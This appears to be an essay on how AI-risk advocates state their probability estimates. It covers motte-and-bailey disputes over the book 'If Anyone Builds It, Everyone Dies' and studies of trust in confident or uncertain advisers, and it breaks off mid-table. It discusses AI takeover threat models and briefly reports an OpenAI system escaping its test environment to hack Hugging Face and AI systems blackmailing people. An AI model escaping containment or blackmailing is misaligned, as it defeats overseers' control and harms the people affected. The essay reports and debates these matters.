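Soares was replying to a reader who warned that such sentences sound like Pascal's mugging, and that people have learned to ignore those appeals. He agreed that people who retreat to this argument do a lot of damage. His test is whether you have conveyed the core of the situation and how dire you think it is. A speaker can fail this test without saying anything false. It also applies to people whose overall estimate is low only because they expect humanity to change course. Soares thinks they should still say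 that the present course leads to disaster.

Another commenter noticed that the sentences Soares approves of are in the first person, while the ones he rejects press the listener to agree, as in "we can all agree" and "even if you think". Speakers who use the first person state their own beliefs and leave listeners free to disagree.

Soares's plane argument is consistent with his rejection of the "even if" sentence, though it looks a little like that sentence, since he told Hagens that nobody would board even on the optimists' odds. Passengers don't need to multiply a tiny chance by a vast number of victims to refuse a 2 percent risk of a crash. The story also includes engineers who warn that everyone on board will die, which is roughly Soares's own position, and he gave his own view on KERA as well.

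But a campaigner who puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 percent and asks only "Would you board a plane with a 2 percent chance of crashing?" would fail Soares's test, because listeners wouldn't learn how dire she thinks the situation is. A clip of Soares that ended before he gave his own view would have the same effect.

Soares has also complained about language that could hide a motte-and-bailey. After he criticised the California bill SB 1047 for not naming the threat of extinction, a commenter replied that the people behind the bill were quite willing to call for constraints that might "help mitigate extreme risks". Soares answered that this wording "lets the speaker pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". An advocate who has given a number and said what it refers to would find that kind of switch much harder to make.

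Soares thinks people at 25 percent and people at 90 percent could both tell an official that the race is reckless and should stop, instead of getting lost in their disagreement. That conclusion is meant to hold at both estimates, but not everyone at 25 percent accepts it. One commenter said they could not honestly call for a stop without saying what kind, because a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. They compared it to Iranian leftists who confidently argued that the Shah's regime had to end. The commenter thought the leftists were right in some sense, but that their slogan was a bad one because so much depended on how the regime ended. So to be sincere, moderates too should repeat the slogans of people at 95 percent only if they think the policy makes sense at their own estimate.

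### Dean Ball's other reasons

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has said he published true arguments that were not the ones that motivated him. He told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he entered the field partly to defend open-source AI, because he worried about AI companies becoming too powerful. He said a company worth $50 trillion would be a serious problem, and that spreading the technology widely would help prevent that. But in his public writing he mostly argued that open source was good for innovation and for spreading the technology. He believed those arguments too, but chose them because they made sense to people at the time.

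One blogger found this infuriating. The blogger accepted that Ball had never lied, and decided that even "lie by omission" was the wrong term. But the blogger thought a reasonable reader would have assumed that Ball's published reasons were his actual ones, and that each mattered to him roughly as much as he emphasized it. The blogger argued that writing is misleading if the writer can foresee that readers will form a false belief from it. In the blogger's view, Ball could have avoided this by adding a sentence that said what really motivated him and that he also endorsed the other arguments. The blogger guessed that this would make a piece about 2 percent longer.

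Schwartzman's example of the judge supports a more lenient verdict. If Ball thought innovation was enough by itself to justify open source, he could honestly publish that reason and leave out the other. But calling the argument "also true" doesn't settle whether he thought so, because a true consideration may still be too weak to justify a policy.

Readers could also judge Ball's arguments about innovation for themselves, whatever his motives. But when an expert says "at least ten percent", most listeners can't check the number and have to rely on her judgement, so a misleading impression of that judgement does more harm. If a listener already believes the risk is ten percent and the advocate argues from there, the listener can check each step, and the advocate's own estimate matters less.

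An advocate might borrow Ball's second defence, which was that he would bet in financial markets on his expectations about AI but needed considerably more confidence before recommending policies that affect many people. Similarly, an advocate might privately believe the risk is 95 percent but publicly argue from ten percent, because that is the most she thinks she can justify to a sceptic. That is a respectable reason for choosing the lower number, but listeners can't guess it. The blogger didn't object to writers following this kind of rule as long as they told the audience.

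### Wording that discloses

Suppose an advocate puts the risk at 95 percent if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, and her audience doesn't know her views. These three sentences would be misleading coming from her.

| Misleading | With disclosure |
|---|---|
| "The risk is at least ten percent, so we should monitor the largest data centres." | "I think superintelligence built with current methods would kill us, and I'm about 95 percent sure. You don't have to agree, because ten percent would be reason enough to monitor the largest data centres." |
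| "Half of AI researchers say there is a ten percent chance that AI kills everyone." | "In a 2023 survey, about half of the researchers who answered gave at least a ten percent chance to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. I'm far more worried than most of them." |
| "You accept a ten percent risk, so you should support an indefinite global ban." | "I want an indefinite global ban, mainly because I put the risk at 95 percent. At ten percent I would still want a short pause, and the means to shut development down later." |

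The first rewrite corrects the impression that her estimate is close to ten percent. The second shows that she can disclose without giving a number, and it fixes the description of the survey. In the third, adding "I put it at 95 percent" would not have been enough, because she would still be claiming that ten percent justifies the ban, which she doesn't believe.

An advocate needs to disclose her estimate in three situations. One is when somebody asks for it. She can openly decline to answer, but a vague reply can mislead. At a Senate hearing, Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, about the risk from artificial general intelligence. Matheny said he didn't know, that it was a really difficult question, and that some measures made sense regardless. One observer thought this misrepresented Matheny's views, but was guessing at what those views were. Saying "I don't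 know" is honest if an advocate has no settled estimate, but it would be a poor answer if she were confident that the risk was 95 percent.

She also needs to disclose her own estimate when other people are likely to quote the lower number alone, as in a headline, a short clip or a social media post. A sentence such as "Whether it is ten percent, as many researchers think, or 95, as I do, we should be monitoring this" is harder to cut in a way that hides her view.

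In the third situation, her demand depends on the higher estimate, as a demand for a decades-long ban usually does. Her audience then needs to know her estimate and how much of the case depends on it.

In other cases she can reasonably leave her estimate out. The audience may already know it, or she may be signing a joint statement or summarising a survey as a teacher or reporter would. She may be asking an AI executive how the company's conduct fits with the executive's own 25 percent estimate, and her estimate doesn't affect that question because it is about the executive's consistency. If she is asking only for something modest, such as protection for employees who report safety problems, she may not need to mention a probability.

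## Applying the checks to documented disputes

Accusations of motte-and-bailey about the ten percent figure seem to be rare, even in 2026, when the figure was in the news. Critics of Hubinger's "more than ten percent" called it a slip or a marketing ploy, and neither charge involves a retreat from a bolder claim. fergusq objected to Chappell's argument from a 1 percent chance of near-term superintelligence because the number was too high and the conclusion wouldn't follow from it anyway. The disputes below concern related pairs of claims, such as "AI could be dangerous" and "AI will probably kill us". They are still worth working through because each includes a written objection and a written reply.

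### Possible doom and probable doom

In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, posted on 13 May 2025, Gross shared a chapter by the novelist George Eliot on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk. Eliot's narrator fears that machines will replace humanity. His friend Trost replies that machines are our slaves and can't do without us. The narrator isn't so sure, because machines might come to repair and reproduce themselves. Gross was surprised by how well Eliot had anticipated modern "AI doomerism".

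A commenter whom others call Matthew thought it was awkward for modern doomers that a Victorian novelist could foresee their core worry, because it then can't depend much on the technical details of today's AI. Another commenter answered that the basic idea, that something smarter than humans might displace us, is simple and that Alan Turing had it too, and that technical knowledge matters when people revise how likely they think it is. Another comment described the simple argument as more persuasive than any technical fact about current systems.

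Matthew then wrote that there "appears to be a motte-and-bailey worth unpacking". He did not dispute the weaker claim, that advanced AI could be risky, and said it needs little evidence, much like the claim that aliens or large-scale human cloning could be dangerous. He said the stronger claim, that doom is likely, needs much more. Many people who make the stronger claim say that technical arguments support it. Matthew thought that if their belief rests on something more general, it is a mistake to debate the technical arguments as though they decided the matter.

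The commenter replied with an analogy to floods. If someone warns you that a flood is coming, you want to know how sure they are of its direction and what the ground around you is like, and you don't much care how well they understand hydrodynamics. The commenter would change their mind substantially and confidently based on that sort of information.

The flood example is a good answer to the demand for technical detail, but it does less to show that doom is likely. Someone who knows where the water is coming from has usually seen the river or talked to someone who has, and people have lived through many floods, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive. The example is also persuasive partly because a flood warning is worth acting on even at ten percent, since moving to higher ground may take only an afternoon.

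Another participant answered the puzzle about 1879 better by separating the chance that someone builds superintelligence soon from the danger if they do. Suppose a person has always put the danger at 90 percent, on general grounds that Eliot could have followed. If watching AI improve raises their estimate that someone will build it within ten years from 5 to 60 percent, their overall estimate for the decade rises from 4.5 to 54 percent, and they need no theory of how the systems work inside. Matthew objected that anyone who had always expected superintelligence eventually had no reason to become more pessimistic just because time was passing. He was right about the risk over all time, but the risk over the next ten years rises, and an early arrival also leaves less time to prepare.

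Matthew's comment is weak as an accusation against anyone in particular. "Could be risky" and "probably doomed" do differ in substance, but he named nobody who had retreated from the second to the first. The commenter who brought up Turing thought that arguments a Victorian could understand might reasonably raise someone's estimate of doom above 5 percent but not above 50. That commenter did not personally think doom was more likely than not, and so had no bold claim to retreat from. Elsewhere in the thread, Matthew quoted the announcement of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which makes the bold claim without hedging, but he quoted nothing in which they fell back on the modest one. Nobody in the exchange treated agreement that AI is risky as agreement that it will probably kill us.

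The two claims did get mixed up, but because of the word "doom". Matthew had to explain that by "belief in AI doom" he meant belief that doom is more likely than not, and the other commenter had been puzzled until that possibility came up. Matthew was right that an argument for one claim is not an argument for the other, but he hadn't pointed to anyone treating it as one.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) makes a much fuller case against the strong claim. The three co-founded the company Mechanize, and they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They take the claim in the book to be what Soares and Yudkowsky really think, and argue that the two have almost no evidence for it. They don't allege a retreat to a weaker claim.

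Soares and Yudkowsky compare training an AI to evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted that humans would evolve to enjoy ice cream, and they think it will be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it has power. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas engineers train an AI by adjusting every connection in its network. They think this is more like raising a child. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. They also expect many AIs to fall between powerless and all-powerful, so they deny that engineers will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

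Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation seems able to count against Soares and Yudkowsky's theory. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail and antisemitism, as evidence of alien drives, though Barnett and colleagues think all of it looks distinctly human. When an AI behaves well, Soares and Yudkowsky answer that its makers trained it to seem friendly. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues say, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office. One reader replied that we have good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. If so, we can learn little either way from the good behaviour of today's AI, and the case for near-certainty has to rest on theory.

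Barnett and colleagues come close to alleging a motte-and-bailey. They say that whenever new evidence seemed to contradict Soares and Yudkowsky, the two maintained that their theories had always been compatible with it. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two were either reinterpreting their past claims or had made vague claims all along. Reinterpreting a bold prediction as a vague one would be a retreat. To prove that this happened, a critic would have to quote both the prediction and the later reinterpretation, with dates, and the essay quotes neither. But the essay does make specific arguments that Soares and Yudkowsky can answer, which Matthew's accusation did not.

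### The title and its missing condition

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (September 2025), Buck Shlegeris made a more precise complaint about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris works on AI safety at Redwood Research and once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares. He called the book's first two parts the best available explanation for a general audience of the basic case that AI might turn against us. He was happy to recommend the book, though he wasn't persuaded of its thesis.

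The authors often say that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to that claim. But the authors also frequently state or imply the title's claim without the condition about techniques, and he has "a huge problem with equivocating" between the two versions.

Shlegeris says they need an extra premise to get from one version to the other. They could argue that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it is coming very soon or because weaker AI won't change much in the meantime. Or they could accept that the world may be very different by then, with powerful AI in use for years and researchers far more experienced at controlling it, but argue that this won't save us. Shlegeris thinks they rely on the second argument. He disagrees with it and complains that they say almost nothing about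 it in the book.

The premise can make a big difference. Suppose someone accepts a 95 percent risk if superintelligence arrives in a world like today's, but sees an 80 percent chance that the world will by then have changed enough to bring the risk down to 30 percent. Their estimate of the risk if anyone builds it is

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30 = 43 percent.

That person agrees with the authors about current techniques and still thinks humanity would probably survive.

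Shlegeris also wrote out a weaker claim that he would fully support. He says it is pretty unclear whether we will survive. There are reasons to think we might prevent an AI takeover, but in his view none is airtight, and many depend on every company with dangerous models taking competent precautions. He says we should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from developers, and that they are not on track to be justifiably confident that powerful AI is safe. This is close to the ten percent argument. Shlegeris wanted the authors to adopt the weaker claim permanently, and wasn't accusing them of using it as a motte.

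Some readers defended the title on its wording. One suggested that "it" could mean superintelligence built with techniques like today's, in which case the title already includes the condition. Another pointed out that the authors state the condition in the first chapter. This reader added that if we can't stop companies from building superintelligence as soon as they can, the world won't have changed enough to matter. This argument is more helpful than reinterpreting "it", because it supplies one of the premises Shlegeris had asked for.

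Another reader defended the other premise. The authors compare current AI alignment research to alchemy. The reader described Shlegeris's hopes as a plan to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI's help. The reader had thought about that plan and found it "only moderately crazy", but believed people hearing about it for the first time should be very worried.

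One commenter defended boldness as a strategy, guessing that another careful warning had a 5 percent chance of shifting public debate and that a shocking book had a 50 percent chance. Someone replied that Shlegeris and Yudkowsky would both say shocking things only if they were true, and that if Yudkowsky had shared Shlegeris's beliefs, he would have found a different, honest title. Nothing in the thread suggests that the book's authors didn't believe its title.

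Shlegeris later said that the book's mistaken thesis had turned out to be a bigger problem than he had thought, because people like him have to recommend the book with a warning that it is overblown and skips important steps.

### Greenblatt's charge and Soares's answer

The explicit accusation came in another discussion that month, against a defender of the book. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) argued on 20 September that many people who disliked the book's title did not disagree with its claim, which was about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and present understanding. Raemon wrote that people who expect AI to be understood dramatically better before it is built do not disagree with that claim.

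Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that this "feels like a motte and bailey". He describes the motte as the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence directly, using roughly current methods and with no better understanding. The bailey is the claim that everyone will die on the current trajectory unless there is a miracle or a long pause. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to do an enormous amount of work for developers before anyone builds superintelligence, so developers probably won't be using current methods by then.

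Ben Pace objected that in a classic motte-and-bailey the motte isn't representative of the bailey. Someone might defend the existence of some sort of god, then make extreme demands about people's sex lives and donations to the church. Pace thought the narrow claim about AI was important in itself, because most people have no idea of the danger and would happily approve training runs that would kill us all. Another commenter pointed out that Greenblatt did consider the narrow claim unrepresentative of the broad one, and Pace accepted this.

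Raemon conceded that his phrasing was "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish, although not that Motte-and-Bailey-ish". He still held that the authors had set a high bar, because progress at the current rate would not count as a real change in understanding. But he accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how much change would be enough, and said he would add this to the post. Greenblatt asked whether the claim was really meant to cover a world in which a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans had each spent 100 years on the problem.

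This is the closest these disputes come to a proven case. Raemon defended a bold title by narrowing it, the narrow and broad claims differ in substance, and he asked for support that the narrow claim did not justify. Near the end of the post, he urged readers to buy the book and not to "awkwardly distance" themselves from it over unimportant differences. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, objected that this blurred the difference between endorsing a cause and accepting its claims. Raemon admitted that he had written the paragraph at five in the morning and wasn't satisfied with it. The overreach was mild and brief. He had disclosed his own estimates, which were about 60 percent that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence and 80 percent that the results would be unrecoverably catastrophic, and he admitted the problem when Greenblatt challenged him.

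Soares joined the same discussion, and his answer matters more because he wrote the book. One of his complaints was that people were faulting a book for general readers because it didn't do justice to their unpublished plans for pitting AIs against AIs. Shlegeris said he meant instead that a lot would have changed by the time anyone could build superintelligence. Soares replied that he doubted developers could "stack lots of dumb labor" into a solution, that finding problems would let them fix those problems, or that humans could tell when the research was on the right track.

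Soares defended the premise that Shlegeris had found missing. He could easily have told his well-informed critics that the book was only ever about current techniques, but he argued for the bold claim instead. Shlegeris has a fair case that the book conflates two different claims, and readers who accept its chapters on current techniques may finish it believing the unconditional claim in its title. But the charge of motte-and-bailey fails because Soares did not retreat to the weaker claim. The book's argument still has an ordinary gap, which Soares said its online resources touch on, and a few more pages in the book would have helped.

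The online resources, which Raemon quotes, soften the title a little by explaining that it doesn't express complete certainty. It is meant the way you might shout "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might find a miracle cure. That weakens the claim from certain to overwhelmingly likely, which is still far above ten percent.

The word "dies" in the title covers outcomes that few readers would guess. Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover would kill most people in expectation, but he tentatively puts the chance that it would leave literally nobody alive at 30 percent. Soares replied that he thinks survival is less likely than Greenblatt does, and that he is also willing to count more outcomes as death, such as an AI replacing us with creatures that are to humans what dogs are to wolves. He defends the title by saying that titles have to be short and that the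 less exotic outcomes mostly involve what ordinary readers would call death. That is reasonable for a title, but a critic could fairly object if he cited "everyone dies" as a literal forecast and then answered Greenblatt by counting replacement with such creatures as death.

Nanda, the DeepMind researcher who called a ten percent risk ridiculously high, also commented on Raemon's post. He took the authors to be defending a risk of more than 98 percent, which he thought was unreasonable. He considered a risk of more than 20 percent highly defensible and enough to support many of the same conclusions. But he didn't think the authors had committed "any great epistemic sin", because he thought they were acting reasonably given what they believed. Raemon answered that Nanda was responding to how confident the authors sounded rather than to their specific arguments.

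### A claim and the confidence it deserves

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made a similar point at greater length in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026). He was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, the reviewer who arrived at 2.6 percent and who had called Soares and Yudkowsky overconfident. Harms considered this a basic misunderstanding, because Soares and Yudkowsky argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should believe this with more than 90 percent probability.

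Harms is also very pessimistic, and attributes this to years of looking for solutions and not finding any. A reader of one short introductory book doesn't have that experience. Harms therefore thinks a non-expert who finishes the book about as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident.

The distinction makes sense because the authors can assert the title claim and a reader can doubt it without either making a mistake. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 5 percent chance before opening the book, and judges that the authors would be five times as likely to produce a case this good if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds go from 1 to 19 to 5 to 19, so the reader should finish at about 21 percent. The authors may have seen enough other evidence to be 95 percent confident. The ten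 percent argument applies to exactly the kind of reader who finishes at 21 percent.

A commenter objected to another of Harms's remarks, that it is "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive. The commenter said that if the foremost expert writes a whole book and the evidence in it is poor, that counts against the idea. Harms replied that it does so only if we would expect good evidence were the idea true. Before the telescope was invented, a bad argument for a wild idea would have given you no reason to believe or disbelieve it. MIRI thinks people will find it hard to agree about such AI before it comes, so the present disagreement is what it would expect.

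Harms is right about the logic, but a theory is hard to test if its supporters expect the evidence to stay inconclusive until it is too late, as Barnett and colleagues complained. This also means that much of the authors' confidence comes from experience that readers can't check.

The commenter then asked why the authors had called the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* if they weren't trying to convince people of that, when they could have picked a title as forbidding as Einstein's *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*. It seemed to Harms that the book was meant to convince people to take the risk seriously, as Bentham's Bulldog does, and not really to make them think the title was clearly true.

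The distinction between a claim and the confidence it deserves doesn't help here. People who put an assertion on the cover of a book normally want readers to believe it, and they imply that they can support it. A doctor who tells a patient "this will kill you" wants the patient to believe it, not just to take health seriously. Harms's account of the aim is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's strategy, which depends on policymakers understanding that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. However, Harms was giving a personal impression of a book that other people wrote, and they may not share it.

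Harms gave up no claim about AI itself, although it does look like a retreat when someone under questioning says that a book was only meant to get people to take a risk seriously. In the essay, Harms keeps the bold claim and explicitly separates it from the question of how far a reader should believe it, so Harms did not present two claims as one. Harms also didn't count Bentham's Bulldog as a convert, and spent most of the essay trying to show that his 2.6 percent is far too low. The charge isn't proven, though the commenter's question about the title still deserves a better answer.

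MIRI could still overreach later by counting every reader who finishes the book with a 21 percent estimate of the risk as a supporter of "dramatic action" to stop AI development, which Harms lists among the book's theses.

### When the accused is a movement

In these disputes, the modest claim and the bold one mostly come from different people. Nanda, Shlegeris and Bentham's Bulldog think the danger is serious but are far from certain of disaster. Soares and Harms expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. The moderates are saying what they believe, and several of them are doing so to criticise the bold claim. A critic could make this look like a retreat by treating them all as one speaker called "AI safety", who announces that everyone will die and, when pressed, says that the risk is surely above 20 percent.

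Shackel would let a critic fault anyone who declares adherence to a shared doctrine. Barnett and colleagues complain that the AI safety community has no such doctrine, with no standard argument and no single text that unifies it. So they picked the book that came closest and held its two authors to what they had written, as other critics can do.

A critic looking for teamwork would find better evidence in Raemon's post. He writes that political groups commonly have an extreme wing and a less extreme wing that help each other, and mentions Malcolm X and Martin Luther King, and good cop and bad cop. He suggests that Yudkowsky's demand for a total shutdown is useful even to people who want something less, because they can say that they don't know about that guy but do want some serious coordination.

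In Raemon's example, the moderate openly disagrees with Yudkowsky, so listeners know where both of them stand. Each may benefit from the other's existence without misleading anyone. If the moderate privately agreed with Yudkowsky and took the moderate position because somebody needed to, that would be understatement, but Raemon's remark about wings is no evidence that anyone has done this.

A person can also honestly emphasize different parts of one view to different audiences. Drake Thomas, who commented on the same post, described arguing on LessWrong that even shoddy approaches to AI safety have some chance of turning out fine. Among people who just think AI is cool, Thomas argues that the technology is insanely dangerous. Thomas believes both and mentions the other point in each place, if only to avoid being taken for a member of the wrong tribe. Someone who quoted only the main point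 from each place could make it look as though Thomas changed position to suit the audience.

An organisation has less excuse than a movement for inconsistent claims. If one of its representatives tells a rally that everyone will die, and another tells a committee that the organisation is only worried about a ten percent chance, the organisation has made both claims, even if neither representative changed their story. People who only sign a joint statement are responsible for the sentence they signed, and a critic who wants to hold them to a bolder claim has to find where they made it.

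## Estimating the effect on credibility

An advocate who commits no motte-and-bailey can still lose an audience's trust through her choice of number. Suppose she thinks the risk is 95 percent. If she says so, people may dismiss her as a crank. If she says only that it is "at least ten percent", some listeners will notice that she hasn't given her own estimate and suspect her of dodging. Others won't notice, but may later learn her estimate and feel misled.

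If she sounds extreme or evasive, the harm is immediate and falls mostly on her. Understating the risk doesn't harm her until someone finds out, but then it may harm other people too.

### Ten advocates and one phrase

Imagine that ten advocates testify to the same legislator over a year, and each tells her that the risk of AI catastrophe is "at least ten percent". Six of them put it at 15 percent and four at 95, so their average estimate is

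(6 × 15 + 4 × 95) / 10 = 47 percent.

None of the witnesses believes the average figure of 47 percent. The legislator reads the phrase in the usual way and assumes that each witness means about 15 percent. She is right about six of them, but her guess is 80 points too low for the other four. Because all ten used the same words, she has learned only that nobody's estimate is below ten percent.

Then a newspaper reports that four of the ten put the risk at 95 percent, without saying which four. Before the report, she might have bet nine to one that an advocate who used the phrase put the risk close to ten percent. The fair odds are now three to two. She now has reason to doubt the six moderates too, although they haven't misled her.

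She might conclude that the danger is worse than she had thought, because the witnesses' average is 47 percent rather than 15. Or she might decide that advocates pick their numbers for effect, and pay less attention to all of them. Both outcomes hurt the moderates, who are either credited with a belief they don't hold or taken less seriously. They can repair some of the damage by telling her their own estimates, but people who saw only a headline won't hear the correction.

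The four could have prevented this by disclosing their estimates. Then the only people to say "at least ten percent" without giving a higher figure would have been those whose estimate was about 15 percent, and the legislator would have known what the phrase meant.

Jacob Coxon made an accusation of this kind when he resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He named nobody, so a reader who believes him cannot tell which of the measured statements in the press are sincere. Researchers who really do put the risk at ten percent therefore come under suspicion too.

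### Experiments on confident advisers

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied how much people trust advisers who sound sure of themselves. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser whose stated confidence averaged either 95 or 30 percent. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

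In a second study of 377 people, some participants never learned whether the advice was correct. The table shows the average credibility ratings, where higher numbers mean more credible.

| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw that the adviser was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Participants saw that the adviser was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Participants got no feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

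Confidence hurt advisers whom participants had seen make mistakes, but helped those whose accuracy participants couldn't check. Without feedback, participants moved their guesses an average of 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's figure, but only 60 percent towards an unsure adviser's. Confidence also made people less inclined to check. When Sah and colleagues let some participants exchange a lottery ticket for feedback, 53 percent of those with an unsure adviser did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one.

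Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in advance, so these results suggest that advocates gain credibility by sounding confident. Someone who is very sure that the risk is about ten percent would presumably gain as much as someone who is very sure that it is 95 percent. However, the participants had a good reason to defer to the advisers, because the researchers had told them that the advisers had seen full-body photographs. Many people would deny that AI risk campaigners have any such advantage.

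Audiences do get some feedback on well-known advocates from their earlier predictions. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, and thinks it has spent plenty of time there. Collier adds that Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years, though he has admitted the mistake. A reader who remembers these errors may see him as the adviser who was confident and wrong. *On AI Doom*, a blog post, describes a couple of weeks spent studying the same circle of people and calls them "disconcertingly right so far". An advocate who states 95 percent invites this kind of scrutiny of their track record.

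### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

An advocate might worry that giving a wide range, or admitting that experts disagree, will make her look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty damages trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one experiment, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some saw only that figure, while others also saw a range or a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

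Van der Bles and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. The researchers then varied a live BBC News article about unemployment and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Adding a range did not detectably change their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

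One of the experiments is more relevant to lower-bound statements. Some participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and others read only the range. Giving only the range lowered trust in the numbers by a little over a third of a standard deviation, while giving both had no significant effect. "At least ten percent" omits both the speaker's best guess and the upper end of the range. If the result carries over, an advocate would do better to say "about 95 percent, and I'd be surprised if it were below 80". But omitting the central figure did not significantly lower trust in the civil servants responsible, so the experiment gives little reason to think that listeners will trust a speaker less for giving only a lower bound.

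Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a study of Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. Averages can hide disagreement, though. In several studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

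Van der Bles and colleagues tested measurable facts, such as unemployment and the number of tigers left in India, rather than forecasts such as p(doom). They point out that people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. Their results suggest that admitting uncertainty is less damaging than experts often fear, but don't show how an audience would react to an advocate who said "somewhere between ten and 99 percent".

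None of these experiments covers an audience that finds out what a speaker held back. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) comes closest, with a laboratory experiment on joint investment. A leader with private information about the returns could advise followers to invest, which was often better for the leader than for them. Leaders protected their credibility by sometimes not recommending investments that might have been profitable, evidently because they expected followers to remember bad advice. But an investor who loses money learns that the advice was poor, whereas the legislator in the earlier example learns that four witnesses withheld their beliefs. She might forgive them if she thinks the policy they asked for was sensible, or she might resent their silence more than an honest mistake.

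### Tests of AI risk messages

Campaigners have tested many messages about AI on the public, but these tests mostly compare topics. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared an advocate who discloses a high estimate of the risk with one who withholds it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death make people defensive, so people may notice a message as stark as the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book and then dismiss it. They base this prediction on psychological theory and did not test the title against a milder warning. If they are right about death, "a ten percent chance that everyone dies" might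 provoke the same defensiveness. They also wrote ten months before millions of people saw Coxon's resignation post, so their evidence that the public pays little attention to extinction is out of date.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 that reacted to scripts as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's system escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed like a far-fetched scare story.

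This is a warning for campaigners who rely on attributed estimates, since quoting the head of an AI company may do little to persuade an audience that distrusts him. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. The participants also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates of measures like those may not need to persuade anyone of a probability.

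The best evidence that bluntness can persuade comes from the Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered objections from a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

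That pattern fits the experiments on advisers, in which confidence worked best on people who couldn't check the advice. But two experts changing their minds is very weak evidence. The study had no comparison group that heard a more cautious speaker, and Soares co-wrote it. The survey also measured people's views of the risk, not their trust in him, and someone can leave a talk more worried about AI and still think the speaker exaggerates.

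An older test, reported in *AI X-risk in the News*, compared news coverage. Yudkowsky's TIME article raised awareness of human extinction from AI among 48 percent of the Americans who read it in April 2023. Items from CNN and CNBC did equally well, and one from The Economist reached 52 percent. Each group had only 50 people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage or disadvantage from Yudkowsky's bluntness.

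### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people a short statement by a fictional AI safety researcher who wants governments to monitor the largest data centres, and randomly assign each participant to one of five versions.

| Version | What the speaker says | What participants learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | "The risk is at least ten percent." | Nothing |
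| Exposed at 95 | The same | She had put the risk at 95 percent in a private email that week |
| Exposed at 15 | The same | She had put the risk at 15 percent in a private email that week |
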